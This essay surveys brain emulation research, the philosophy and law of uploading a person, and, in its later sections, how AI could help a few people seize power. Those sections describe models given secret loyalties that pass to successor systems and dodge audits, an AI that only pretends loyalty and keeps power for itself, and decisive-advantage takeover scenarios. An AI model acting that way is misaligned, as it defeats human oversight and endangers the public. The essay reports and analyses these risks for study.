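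Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, reviewed the progress since. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome but only about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, mainly because AI now does most of the tracing. At that price, reconstructing all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fly brain would cost about $14 million.

| | Neurons | Wiring reconstructed so far | Cost at $100 a neuron |
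|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | The whole brain | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2 percent | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth | $8.6 trillion |

The human figure is probably too low, because human neurons are larger and more complicated than a fish's. The images would also fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives, before compression.

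The mouse sample is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of its neurons by hand. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, and the McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years for the whole mouse brain. The human sample is also one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

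Computers can already run models much larger than these maps. Health Tech World's *Massive virtual brain allows researchers to study disease like never before* (2025) describes a simulation of an entire mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons, and another team has run a simplified network of 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. But nobody has traced the wiring of a whole mouse cortex or a human brain, so these models have to fill in most of their connections from statistics and don't copy any individual's brain.

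Better maps of the fly's nervous system are filling some of the gaps in Eon's demonstration. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presents a map of a male fly's nervous system with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The map includes the nerve cord, so a future model could replace some of Eon's ready-made controllers with circuits mapped from a real fly. Eon compares its few command neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let you predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. But another map, covered in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, suggests that local circuits control much of a fly's behaviour, so the command neurons alone may not be enough to predict it.

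Stanford University began a project in November 2026 to model the human brain, though it is further from uploading than it sounds. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists will collect data for five years to train the model, and that people still question whether it will be feasible or useful. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), volunteers will watch and describe scenes while powerful scanners record their brain activity. The scanners are harmless but cannot pick out single neurons. The model could become very good at predicting brain activity, which might help patients, without containing any particular person's wiring.

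Zanichelli and colleagues would call such a model a simulation, because it matches what a brain does without reproducing the causes. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if you asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

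### Whether a preserved brain holds enough information

The biggest scientific uncertainty is whether researchers could work out how a brain behaves from its preserved structure. In small animals, they can check their models against recordings of living neurons, though no one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, they can record about a million neurons, and physical limits may make it impossible to record every neuron in a much larger brain. To emulate a human brain, they would have to infer what most neurons do from their shape, connections and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn how to do this first in worms, fish and flies, where they can check the answers.

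Neuroscientists disagree about whether mind uploading would work. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists that Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published in 2025, about 70 percent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. Yet the median respondent gave only about a 40 percent chance that a preserved brain would contain enough information for a successful emulation. These views are compatible, since the wiring might contain the memories but not something else that the brain needs to run.

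The survey's median forecasts for successful emulation were 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. People who work on emulation are more optimistic. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, gives three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish and "a few decades" for humans. These specialists know the methods best but also have the most reason to hope. Either forecast could be too late if AI takes over much more of the work, as it already has with tracing. But Kurzweil's date of about 2040 for human uploading still looks much too early, because people have to prepare the tissue, run the microscopes and experiment on living animals.

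### Whether emulation should come before superintelligence

Andregg presents uploading as an alternative to a future in which a few companies build opaque AI systems and everyone else hopes for the best. A good upload, he writes, would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". If he is right, engineers would not have to work out how to give a machine the right goals, because an upload would already have the goals of the person it copied. The first minds to outpace ordinary people would then at least be human.

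This is a serious argument, but it only holds if the copy is very good. Early emulations would probably leave things out, as the fly model leaves out the chemicals that carry hunger and arousal. A human emulation with similar gaps might reason well but lack the affection or guilt that made the original person safe to live with. Even a perfect copy would be only as trustworthy as the person scanned. Many people with normal human values have abused power, and an upload that could copy itself and think faster than everyone else would have a great deal of it.

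Sandberg, who now advises Eon, and the computer scientist Peter Eckersley concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, while computers were still slow. If the first emulation needed an entire data centre to run at human speed, society would have years to get used to a handful of uploads. If the scan came later, after computers had doubled in efficiency twenty times, the same data centre could run a million copies at once.

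Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before scientists fully understood them, because more people would then be among the first uploads. To them, emulation looked fairly safe and open research looked best if owners could protect their computers. But if thieves could easily steal computing time, emulation could upset the balance of power between countries, and openness might make matters worse.

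The AI boom has weakened Eckersley and Sandberg's main argument since 2013. One of today's best AI chips does very roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so the roadmap's simplest estimate of 10¹⁸ would take about a thousand chips, and the largest data centres have hundreds of thousands. Memory and the links between chips would become limits before raw speed did. But if simple models of neurons turned out to be enough, there might already be enough chips to run the first good scan many times over when it arrived. If an emulation needed 10²² calculations a second, it would take ten million chips, and the slow start that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for would still be possible.

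Bostrom was more doubtful in *Superintelligence*. He accepted that uploads might make the later arrival of superintelligent AI safer, since they could think faster about how to control it and would have human motives. But humanity would have to survive two dangerous changes instead of one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going straight to superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If the arrival of uploads carried a 10 percent risk and then reduced the later risk from 20 percent to 12, the total would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.88, or about 21 percent, which is no better than going straight to superintelligence. Bostrom thought that developing emulation first would appeal only to someone quite pessimistic about how well ordinary humans would manage the arrival of superintelligence.

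Bostrom also worried that emulation research might never produce an emulation. Long before scientists could copy a whole person, they might learn enough about how the brain learns to build a powerful AI on the same principles. Such a system would have some of the brain's abilities but no person's values, and Bostrom thought it could be more dangerous than an AI that engineers had designed from scratch. If, in the example, an emulation programme had an even chance of producing this kind of AI first, and that AI carried a 30 percent risk, the total risk would rise to about 25 percent.

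Andregg's announcement gives some support to this worry. In his list of the benefits of emulation, the discovery of "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented" comes just before uploading. The Allen Institute also hopes that emulation will help AI systems learn more efficiently. Still, the danger that emulation will speed up AI is probably smaller than it looked in 2014, because AI companies have since come very far without much help from neuroscience.

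The larger difficulty now is time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could speed it up considerably. But AI already does a substantial share of the research at a leading AI company, while optimists expect human brain emulation to take decades. For uploads to come first, governments would probably have to hold back superintelligence for most of that time. If they could do that, they would need uploads much less as protection against it.

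## An uploaded person: survival, ownership and legal protection

Suppose engineers have learned to scan and simulate a human brain, which may take the rest of this century or longer. Ruth, a healthy 71-year-old music teacher in Salt Lake City, is thinking of paying a company to upload her. She wants to know whether she would survive and what the company could do to her afterwards.

### Whether the upload would be conscious

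Chalmers describes three kinds of uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians would slice and scan Ruth's preserved brain, as researchers did with the fly's, and then emulate it. In gradual uploading, tiny robots would each attach to a neuron, learn to imitate it and take over its work, until a computer was running the whole brain. In non-destructive uploading, a scanner would read her living brain in full detail and leave it intact.

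Ruth would survive only if the upload was conscious and was also Ruth. To argue that it would be conscious, Chalmers imagines gradual uploading, in which artificial parts replace her neurons one at a time. Each part responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did, so her behaviour never changes, and at the end she still says she is conscious. If her consciousness had gone, it must have either vanished when a single neuron was replaced, which seems arbitrary, or faded. Halfway through a fade, Ruth might see only in black and white while sincerely describing her curtains as red. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that somebody whose mind works normally could be so wrong about her own experience.

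People can be that wrong, though. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. However, they have brain damage and walk into furniture, while Ruth would function perfectly. The argument is therefore fairly persuasive if the new parts are perfect substitutes, but less so if the scan missed something.

Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious. On their view, a simulated brain is no more conscious than a simulated rainstorm is wet. Chalmers replies that some properties survive simulation, since a simulated computer really computes. No instrument can detect consciousness directly, so nobody can test whether it survives simulation too.

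### The argument from a surviving original

Even a conscious upload might be somebody else. Suppose the company scans Ruth without harming her. She walks home, and an emulation with all her memories wakes up in the company's computer. Most people would say that the woman walking home is Ruth, and that she still owns her house and is still married to her husband. Chalmers builds his argument for pessimism on this case:

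1. In non-destructive uploading, the upload is not Ruth.
2. If the upload is not Ruth in non-destructive uploading, it is not Ruth in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, the upload is not Ruth.

The second premise is plausible because the emulation could be identical in both cases. It is hard to see how destroying a brain in one room could turn a program in another room into Ruth.

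Kurzweil seems to accept the first premise. *Uploading* (Cobos-Sanchiz, 2020) reports Kurzweil's view that a copy made during his lifetime would start out the same as him but would not be him. Cobos-Sanchiz thinks the difficulty disappears if the company switches on the upload only after Ruth's death, because nobody else could then claim to be her. She would wake up in the computer much as she wakes up every morning.

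This reply makes survival depend on events elsewhere. If the upload had lived as Ruth for a week and a hospital then found her body alive, the upload would have to stop being Ruth, or never have been her, though nothing about it had changed. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point with a case retold in *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect*. A man called Charles seems to remember the whole life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Williams observed that Charles's brother could have the same memories, and they could not both be Fawkes. So having someone's memories doesn't seem to be enough to make you that person.

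### The argument from gradual replacement

Chalmers's argument for optimism starts from a slower procedure. Every month for 100 months, surgeons replace 1 percent of Ruth's brain with circuits that do the same job.

1. After each replacement, she is the same person as the month before.
2. If she is the same person after each replacement, she is the same person after all 100.
3. So the fully uploaded Ruth is still Ruth.

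Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say in which month Ruth died. The surgeons could also replace one neuron at a time. People routinely lose neurons, so it is hard to believe that losing one could kill anybody. Chalmers shortens the procedure from years to hours, then to seconds. If Ruth survives all of these versions, he asks, why would she not survive an instant replacement, which is just destructive uploading?

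Arguments built from many tiny steps can go wrong. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons gradually replacing a person's cells with copies of Greta Garbo's until the patient ended up as Garbo. A defender of Chalmers can answer that Ruth's memories and character stay the same throughout, while those of Parfit's patient change.

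A pessimist can also accept that people would survive gradual uploading but not instant uploading. Most people think a ship survives if shipwrights replace its planks one by one, but not if they build a duplicate from new planks and burn the original. Ruth's survival may likewise depend on the intermediate stages. Chalmers regards this as the pessimist's best reply. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading. Destructive scanning is the only kind that researchers are anywhere near achieving.

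### Whether identity matters, and whether a person is a body

Parfit doubted that identity is what people should care about. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of Ruth's brain into two new bodies, and both patients wake up with her memories and character. They can't both be Ruth, because they are two people. But it would be odd to say that Ruth has died, since she would have counted as surviving if only one of the halves had been transplanted successfully. Parfit concluded that what matters is the continuity of memory, intention and character, which can hold between Ruth and more than one later person.

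Parfit's view would let Ruth stop worrying about whether the upload was strictly her, but how much it would console her depends on what she wants. The upload would be enough if she wants someone who loves her grandchildren and will finish her book of piano exercises. If she wants to go on having experiences herself, she may feel that Parfit's view doesn't address her concern, though he would reply that there is nothing further to want.

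Other philosophers, including Eric Olson, think that a person is a living human organism. Ruth was once a newborn with no memories, and she could one day be in a coma with no thoughts, but she would be the same organism throughout. An organism cannot move into a computer, so on this view Ruth would not survive even gradual uploading. Brain transplants are a problem for this view, because most people think that Ruth would go wherever her brain went. But even they may think that she would survive only if the brain itself were moved.

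A 2009 survey cited by Chalmers asked 931 philosophers about a related case, a machine that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. 38 percent leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death. A 2020 survey asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. More than half of the philosophers leaned towards death and just over a quarter towards survival.

### Agar's wager and control over death

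Ruth has to decide without an answer, and the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that this uncertainty is a reason to refuse. He calls his argument Searle's wager, after John Searle, who held that running a program cannot by itself produce a mind. If Searle is right, uploading would kill Ruth and leave a machine that feels nothing. If he is wrong, Ruth would gain something by uploading, but Agar thinks she would gain less than it seems, because a society able to upload people would also have excellent medicine for those who refused. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* also gives the chance that uploads lack consciousness as a reason not to upload.

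The wager depends on how much Ruth would gain. If refusing gives her 100 more good years and a successful upload gives her 125, she should upload only if her chance of surviving the procedure is above 100/125, or 80 percent. If a successful upload gives her 10,000 years and she values every year equally, a chance above 1 percent is enough. Agar's argument is therefore strong for healthy people who expect a long life without uploading, but weak for someone with a month to live and weaker still for someone who has already died and left a preserved brain.

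Watching earlier customers would not help Ruth estimate her chances of survival. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, noted that a faithful emulation of an uploading enthusiast would by definition still be enthusiastic. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who have been uploaded, doubts about their survival will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". He may well be right, but the doubts would fade just as fast if none of those friends and relatives had survived.

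Uploading is meant to give people control over death, but if the pessimists are right, it would kill Ruth, and she could choose only when. Backups would protect the upload against fires and broken disks, but they would not keep her alive. Even if the optimists are right, her control would be incomplete, because she could neither check the result nor undo it.

### What the company could do to her

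If Ruth does survive, she will live on somebody else's computer. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* points out that people who think the upload would really be them may be more afraid of running on a system whose controller doesn't care about their interests.

| What the operator could do | The nearest thing one person can do to another now |
|---|---|
| Pause Ruth | Keep a patient unconscious, while the body ages and needs constant care |
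| Copy her | Nothing comparable |
| Reset her to last Tuesday | Give a drug that blocks new memories for a few hours |
| Edit her beliefs or wishes | Use propaganda, drugs or brain surgery, with crude and uncertain results |
| Speed her up | Nothing comparable |
| Delete her | Kill, leaving a body or a missing person for the police to look for |

Combining these powers would be worse than using any one of them alone. Suppose Ruth pays for her computing time by giving online piano lessons. Before discussing her fee, the company could make 500 copies of her, offer each a different amount, and delete them all. It would then know the lowest fee she would accept, without her knowing that the copies had existed. If the company locked her in an empty virtual room and ran her at a thousand times normal speed for a weekend, she would experience about five and a half years of solitary confinement.

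Slaveholders could sell the people they enslaved, and often got away with killing them. But enslaved people kept their own thoughts, and some planned escapes and revolts. If Ruth's emulation were well understood, its operator could find such a plan in her memory and delete it, along with her wish to leave. She would then say truthfully that she was content. An inspector could not discover the change by interviewing her, so protecting her would require someone other than the operator to keep records of what the operator did to her files.

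In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) applies the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability to this position. Ruth is vulnerable to the company if she needs something to live well that she can get only from the company, and the company may withhold it as it pleases. She would be less vulnerable if other companies could also run her, or if rules limited when this one could refuse.

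Chomanski uses a thought experiment to test whether it is ever right to create somebody so dependent. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but another person will control a device in the child's body that can alter its personality or kill it. Accepting seems fine in a world where everybody always acts justly, but would be monstrous in a world of sadists. Real people fall in between, so Chomanski thinks the answer depends on institutions, and favours competition among many of them over one central authority.

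Competition would help protect Ruth from high prices and poor service, but less from being copied. If she moved to another company, the old one could secretly keep a version of her, and she could never prove that it hadn't. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* describes an advocate who compares the danger to online theft from banks and wants his own upload to have encryption, a locator and a self-erase function in case somebody steals it. Unlike stolen money, though, five years of solitary confinement can't be refunded. The self-erase function would also kill the stolen copy, which would have as good a claim to being a person as any other upload.

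Even if the uploaded Ruth is the same person who agreed to all this, her consent shouldn't settle the matter in the company's favor, because the law does not let people sell themselves into slavery. Chomanski accepts a pilot's power over airline passengers partly because they choose to fly, but he argues that an emulation makes no such choice, since nobody can ask it before it exists. Ruth did choose if the optimists about survival are right, but if the pessimists are right, she signed a contract that bound another person.

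### Sandberg's principles

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, argues that people should assume as a precaution that an emulation has whatever mental life the original had, until somebody shows otherwise. For animals, *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers would treat a virtual mouse as they should treat a real one. Gizmodo reports that he suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers.

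Sandberg applies the same reasoning to humans. If doctors may not switch off a living patient with severe brain damage, operators may not switch off an emulation in the same condition. Early attempts at emulating people could easily go wrong, and in a passage BioEdge quotes, Sandberg admits that researchers might end up caring for many emulated "patients" who use a lot of resources without helping to improve the technology. Pausing them would use fewer resources and harm them less than deletion, though a permanent pause is hard to tell from death.

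Sandberg also proposes a right to run in real time, so that an emulation can keep up with the people it loves. Without that right, Ruth's company could save electricity by slowing her down so much that a phone call with her daughter would take a month. He worries about theft and tampering too, because an emulation's mind "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system".

Some harms have no settled name. If a fault destroys Ruth and the company restores her from last night's backup, she survives but loses a day. Sandberg called such losses "partial deaths" in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He suggests that deleting an emulation might not be like killing a person, because a program can be copied perfectly and run again, while the physics of a living brain may rule out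 a perfect copy. This argument is somewhat plausible when the emulation is restarted after deletion, but it doesn't justify deleting the last copy or making a copy suffer before deleting it.

Sandberg's caution makes practical sense, because ignoring his principles could mean torturing emulations that can feel, while following them wastes only money if emulations feel nothing. But the principles are advice, and a company that found them expensive could ignore them.

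### What people think of uploading

Whether voters would protect Ruth may depend on how they feel about what she did. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people. Participants read about a scientist who lets tiny machines replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up in the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" on a seven-point scale.

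The first study surveyed 268 Americans online. For the next, the researchers randomly gave 160 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, one of four versions of the story, in which the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination made no significant difference. Another 221 library visitors read versions that varied whether his heart stopped and whether the story described how he felt afterwards. Neither change made a significant difference. With only about 40 to 55 people reading each version, the experiments could easily have missed small effects.

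Differences between the participants mattered more. People who cared a lot about moral purity disapproved more, and science fiction fans approved more. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters also disapproved more, both in the library and in a final online survey of 303 Finns recruited through student associations. In that survey, each extra point on the seven-point science fiction scale was associated with about 0.2 points more approval. All the measures together explained only 9 percent of the variation in approval. Laakasuo told PsyPost that his group had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust and still could not explain it.

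Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, surveyed 1,007 people about their beliefs about death and their approval of mind uploading. Average approval was 4.58 out of 7 among people who believed in no afterlife, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91 among believers. All three averages are close to the middle of the scale, so the typical participant neither strongly approved nor strongly disapproved. Approval was also slightly lower among people who felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things.

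*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, 2021) found that people with Machiavellian traits, who readily manipulate others for their own gain, looked more favourably on uploading. The paper treats this as support for the fear that selfish people would adopt the technology disproportionately and abuse it. The evidence for that is thin, because participants judged stories about a fictional scientist, and approving of the scientist's upload doesn't show that they would have their own brains sliced. The stories also stated that the scientist woke up afterwards, so they can't show whether people believe an uploaded person would wake up.

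*Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 128 people about their own preferences after showing them clips of uploaded characters from a television series and a video game. Just over half wanted a physical body after being uploaded, and life as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular choice. An avatar may be all that Ruth's company offers. The participants also worried that the technology would widen the gap between rich and poor.

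### Rules on brain data in Chile and at UNESCO

No country has a law written for uploads. The closest rules protect information about the brain. Since October 2021, Chile's constitution has required that technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law give special protection to brain activity and information drawn from it.

Chile's Supreme Court applied the change in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the change, had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The headset recorded his brain waves and stored them on the company's servers. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymous data for research. The court held that such research needed his specific consent. It ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

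If Ruth lived in Chile, these rules would protect her before the upload by barring a company from secretly recording her brain activity and building a model from it. They would help much less afterwards. Under Chile's civil code, a person's legal existence begins at birth and ends at natural death. An emulation switched on after Ruth's death would not qualify as a new person, because it was never born, or as Ruth, because she had died. The remedy that Girardi won, deletion of the misused data, protects a headset owner but would kill Ruth's emulation if the data were her running mind.

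UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. In it, they call on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, require informed consent, and guard against employers who use brain data to monitor their staff. They also advise against using neurotechnology on children for non-medical purposes. These protections are sensible for people who wear headsets or have implants, and they could shape the consent form that Ruth signs. But the recommendation is not binding, and it covers technology applied to a nervous system, which an upload no longer has.

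The Indian think tank ORF (2026) warns of dangers closer to Ruth's situation, including involuntary cloning and forced simulation. It calls for security systems that would check an emulation's identity and the integrity of its memories. Such systems could show that somebody had altered Ruth, but she would still need a legal right to object.

### State laws in the United States

Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California's law gives residents some control over what companies do with the data, including a right to have it deleted. But it defines neural data as information from measuring nervous system activity. A company that scans Ruth's preserved brain measures its structure, because dead tissue has no activity. The law might therefore not cover the most complete record anyone could make of her mind, even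 though it covers a few minutes of brain waves from a meditation headset. Colorado's wording also covers the brain's properties and composition, but only if a company uses the data for identification, and Ruth's company would use the scan to run her.

Other states have made it harder for her to become a legal person. Idaho passed a law in 2022 against granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals or inanimate objects. Utah, where Ruth lives, did something similar in 2024. A judge would have to decide whether an emulated human counts as artificial intelligence and, if not, whether she is an inanimate object. If either applies, she could not own the house she used to live in, sue the company or refuse its instructions. Her heirs might have some claim to the scan, but only as its owners, and they might decide to stop paying for its hosting.

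These laws have a reasonable purpose, because if software could be a legal person, a company could create new claimants or voters by copying files. But lawmakers could deal with that by restricting copies, without denying all uploads legal standing. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that two beings deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way, and that some possible AI systems would not differ from humans in any such way. A faithful emulation of Ruth would be one of the best examples of such a system.

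### Metzinger's moratorium

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks nobody should create such beings yet. In 2021 he proposed a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He fears that engineers could unknowingly cause enormous suffering in beings with no legal rights and nobody to speak for them. Metzinger gives special weight to preventing suffering, but *The problem of artificial suffering*, a summary of his argument, points out that the argument also holds under most ethical theories that judge actions by their results.

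Unlike a ban on superintelligence, the moratorium would apply even to an upload with ordinary abilities. It would prevent every abuse in the table by preventing uploads from being created. But it would not help an upload that somebody created illegally, who would still need rights, and it would take away a dying person's only chance, if uploading really is a chance. The moratorium would also be hard to apply to AI companies. They can say that they aim only to make useful products, and without a test for consciousness, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that they knew of the risk. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, suggest that it may be unrealistic to avoid creating AI systems that deserve moral concern.

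An end date of 2050 fits uploading poorly. If the surveyed neuroscientists' median forecasts for emulation are right, such a ban would mostly affect research on worms and insects, and would expire about 75 years before anyone could upload Ruth.

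## How AI and copied minds could give a few people control over the rest

A company that runs an upload has nearly complete power over that person. If it ran thousands of uploads who were loyal to its owner, they could help the owner gain power over everybody else. AI systems that obeyed one person could help that person in the same way, and engineers are much closer to building those.

### Why rulers have needed other people

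In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the lawmakers out. Many soldiers held back, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree within three hours. A coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament.

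Anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the country running, and these people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the Oxford research group Forethought, argues that if AI systems could do their work, a few plotters might seize power almost alone.

Kulveit and colleagues expect citizens to lose influence gradually as states stop needing them. In 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled human power grabs*, Davidson worries that a small group will use the same change to seize power suddenly.

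### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey whoever holds the office. Yoon's soldiers hesitated because they had their own idea of their duty, but a system trained only to follow the chain of command would have no such idea. The replacement might be legal and even save money. The danger would become obvious only when the leader gave an unlawful order and nobody was left to refuse it.

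Another route is a secret loyalty, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes as somebody deliberately making a model advance a particular person's interests without disclosing this. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about AI systems that help build their successors, because a loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach the systems that run an army. Outside audits can miss such loyalties, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026).

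People inside an AI company or a government could also keep the best systems to themselves. They would then have better strategic advice, hacking tools and weapons designs than anybody trying to stop them. Anthropic's researchers already use models that outsiders cannot, though having early access is very different from planning a coup.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to turn these advantages into power. If armies come to rely on robots, plotters might take command of some of the robots. They wouldn't need all of them, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside. A company with enough automated factories might build a force of its own. Or an elected leader might use AI to watch opponents, sway voters and replace uncooperative officials until elections no longer mattered.

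The last of these looks the most likely in the near future. It needs software rather than robot soldiers, and elected leaders have often dismantled democracies without AI. A private robot army is the least likely, because other people would probably notice the factories building it. Nobody has carried out any of these plans with advanced AI, so the case rests on the history of coups and forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

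A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and would have few humans left to keep it under control. An AI that was only pretending to be loyal could keep power for itself. This risk gives would-be dictators a selfish reason to hold back, but only if they doubt the AI's loyalty.

### Safeguards against a coup

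Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to ban the use of their models for coups, in the rules they train the models to follow and in their contracts with governments. They also want companies to let independent experts check the models for secret loyalties, to protect the models from tampering, and to give several separate groups access to their most powerful systems. They want governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and to buy military AI from more than one supplier.

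Using several suppliers for military AI protects well against secret loyalties, because one dishonest developer would control only part of the army. It protects much less against a president whom all the systems openly obey.

For that case, the systems would need to refuse illegal orders, but it can be hard to judge quickly whether an order is legal. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had broken the law and remove him from office. A military robot might have only a few minutes to decide, and its decision would depend on who had trained it to interpret the law. If a company had done the training, that company would have gained something like a veto over the army. A system that can refuse its government's orders is also harder for that government to correct. It would cause fewer problems if the systems refused only flagrantly illegal orders, such as an order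 to fire on a parliament, and otherwise waited for a human court.

These safeguards will be easier to agree on early. As long as nobody knows who will get the chance to seize power, every politician and company has reason to fear that a rival will.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A coup takes over one country, but Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* whether the leader in AI could take over the world. He called a lead large enough to do this a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner treated such an advantage as almost certain and concluded that democracies had to reach superintelligence before China.

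The advantage a lead gives depends on the speed of progress. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable, which might not be enough to win a war. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. So people who expect an intelligence explosion tend to take the possibility of a decisive advantage more seriously than people who expect steady progress.

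AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* summarises the case against one project gaining a decisive advantage, then tries to answer it. Sceptics argue that sudden jumps in technology are rare, and that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They add that ideas spread by trade and theft, and that weaker rivals form coalitions against the strongest. Today's distribution of power supports the sceptics a little. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1 percent.

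The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, and it did not take over the world. But it had only about 50 bombs as late as 1948, and Bostrom's term describes what a leader could do, even if it chooses not to. Soviet spies had stolen important parts of the design, which narrowed the American lead without closing it. If AI capability doubled every month, even a rival with much better spies, always one month behind, would have only half the leader's capability.

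A superintelligent attacker would still face the threat of nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could remove this threat by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or building a leak-proof missile defence. It also reports the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such plans even if a superintelligence had made them.

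Fearon may be right, but governments could still go to war over a decisive advantage that did not exist. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two states could easily disagree about which was ahead. Rendall and colleagues think a state afraid of losing its deterrent might be quick to attack in a crisis. A race would also encourage both sides to neglect safety, which could leave neither in control of the result.

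### A single decision-maker for the world

A project that used a decisive advantage to stop everyone else from catching up would become what Bostrom (2005) calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would grow into a world government without anyone planning it.

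Bostrom thinks a singleton could do a lot of good, such as ending arms races or stopping a few people from using a new technology to take most of the world's resources. Today's states struggle to solve such problems because each gains by breaking an agreement that the others keep.

His main worry is a bad singleton, a single authority that runs everything. When one country adopts ruinous policies, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. None of that would work under a singleton, and good enough surveillance might keep it in power for ever.

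Bostrom believes that a singleton will probably form eventually. He cites the growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations. This evidence is rather weak because empires also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. His better argument is that surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to establish, though he notes that cryptography could make some kinds harder.

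### How copying drives wages down

Uploads could concentrate power through the labour market before anyone attempted a coup. The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) analyses a world of brain emulations, which he calls "ems".

Suppose a tax lawyer earns $100,000 a year and an emulation of her can do the same work on hardware that costs $20,000 a year to rent. Running a copy can make someone $80,000 a year, so people run more copies, and the price of tax advice falls until a copy earns only about $20,000. A human lawyer who has to pay for food and a flat cannot compete at that price. If the hardware gets cheaper, wages fall further.

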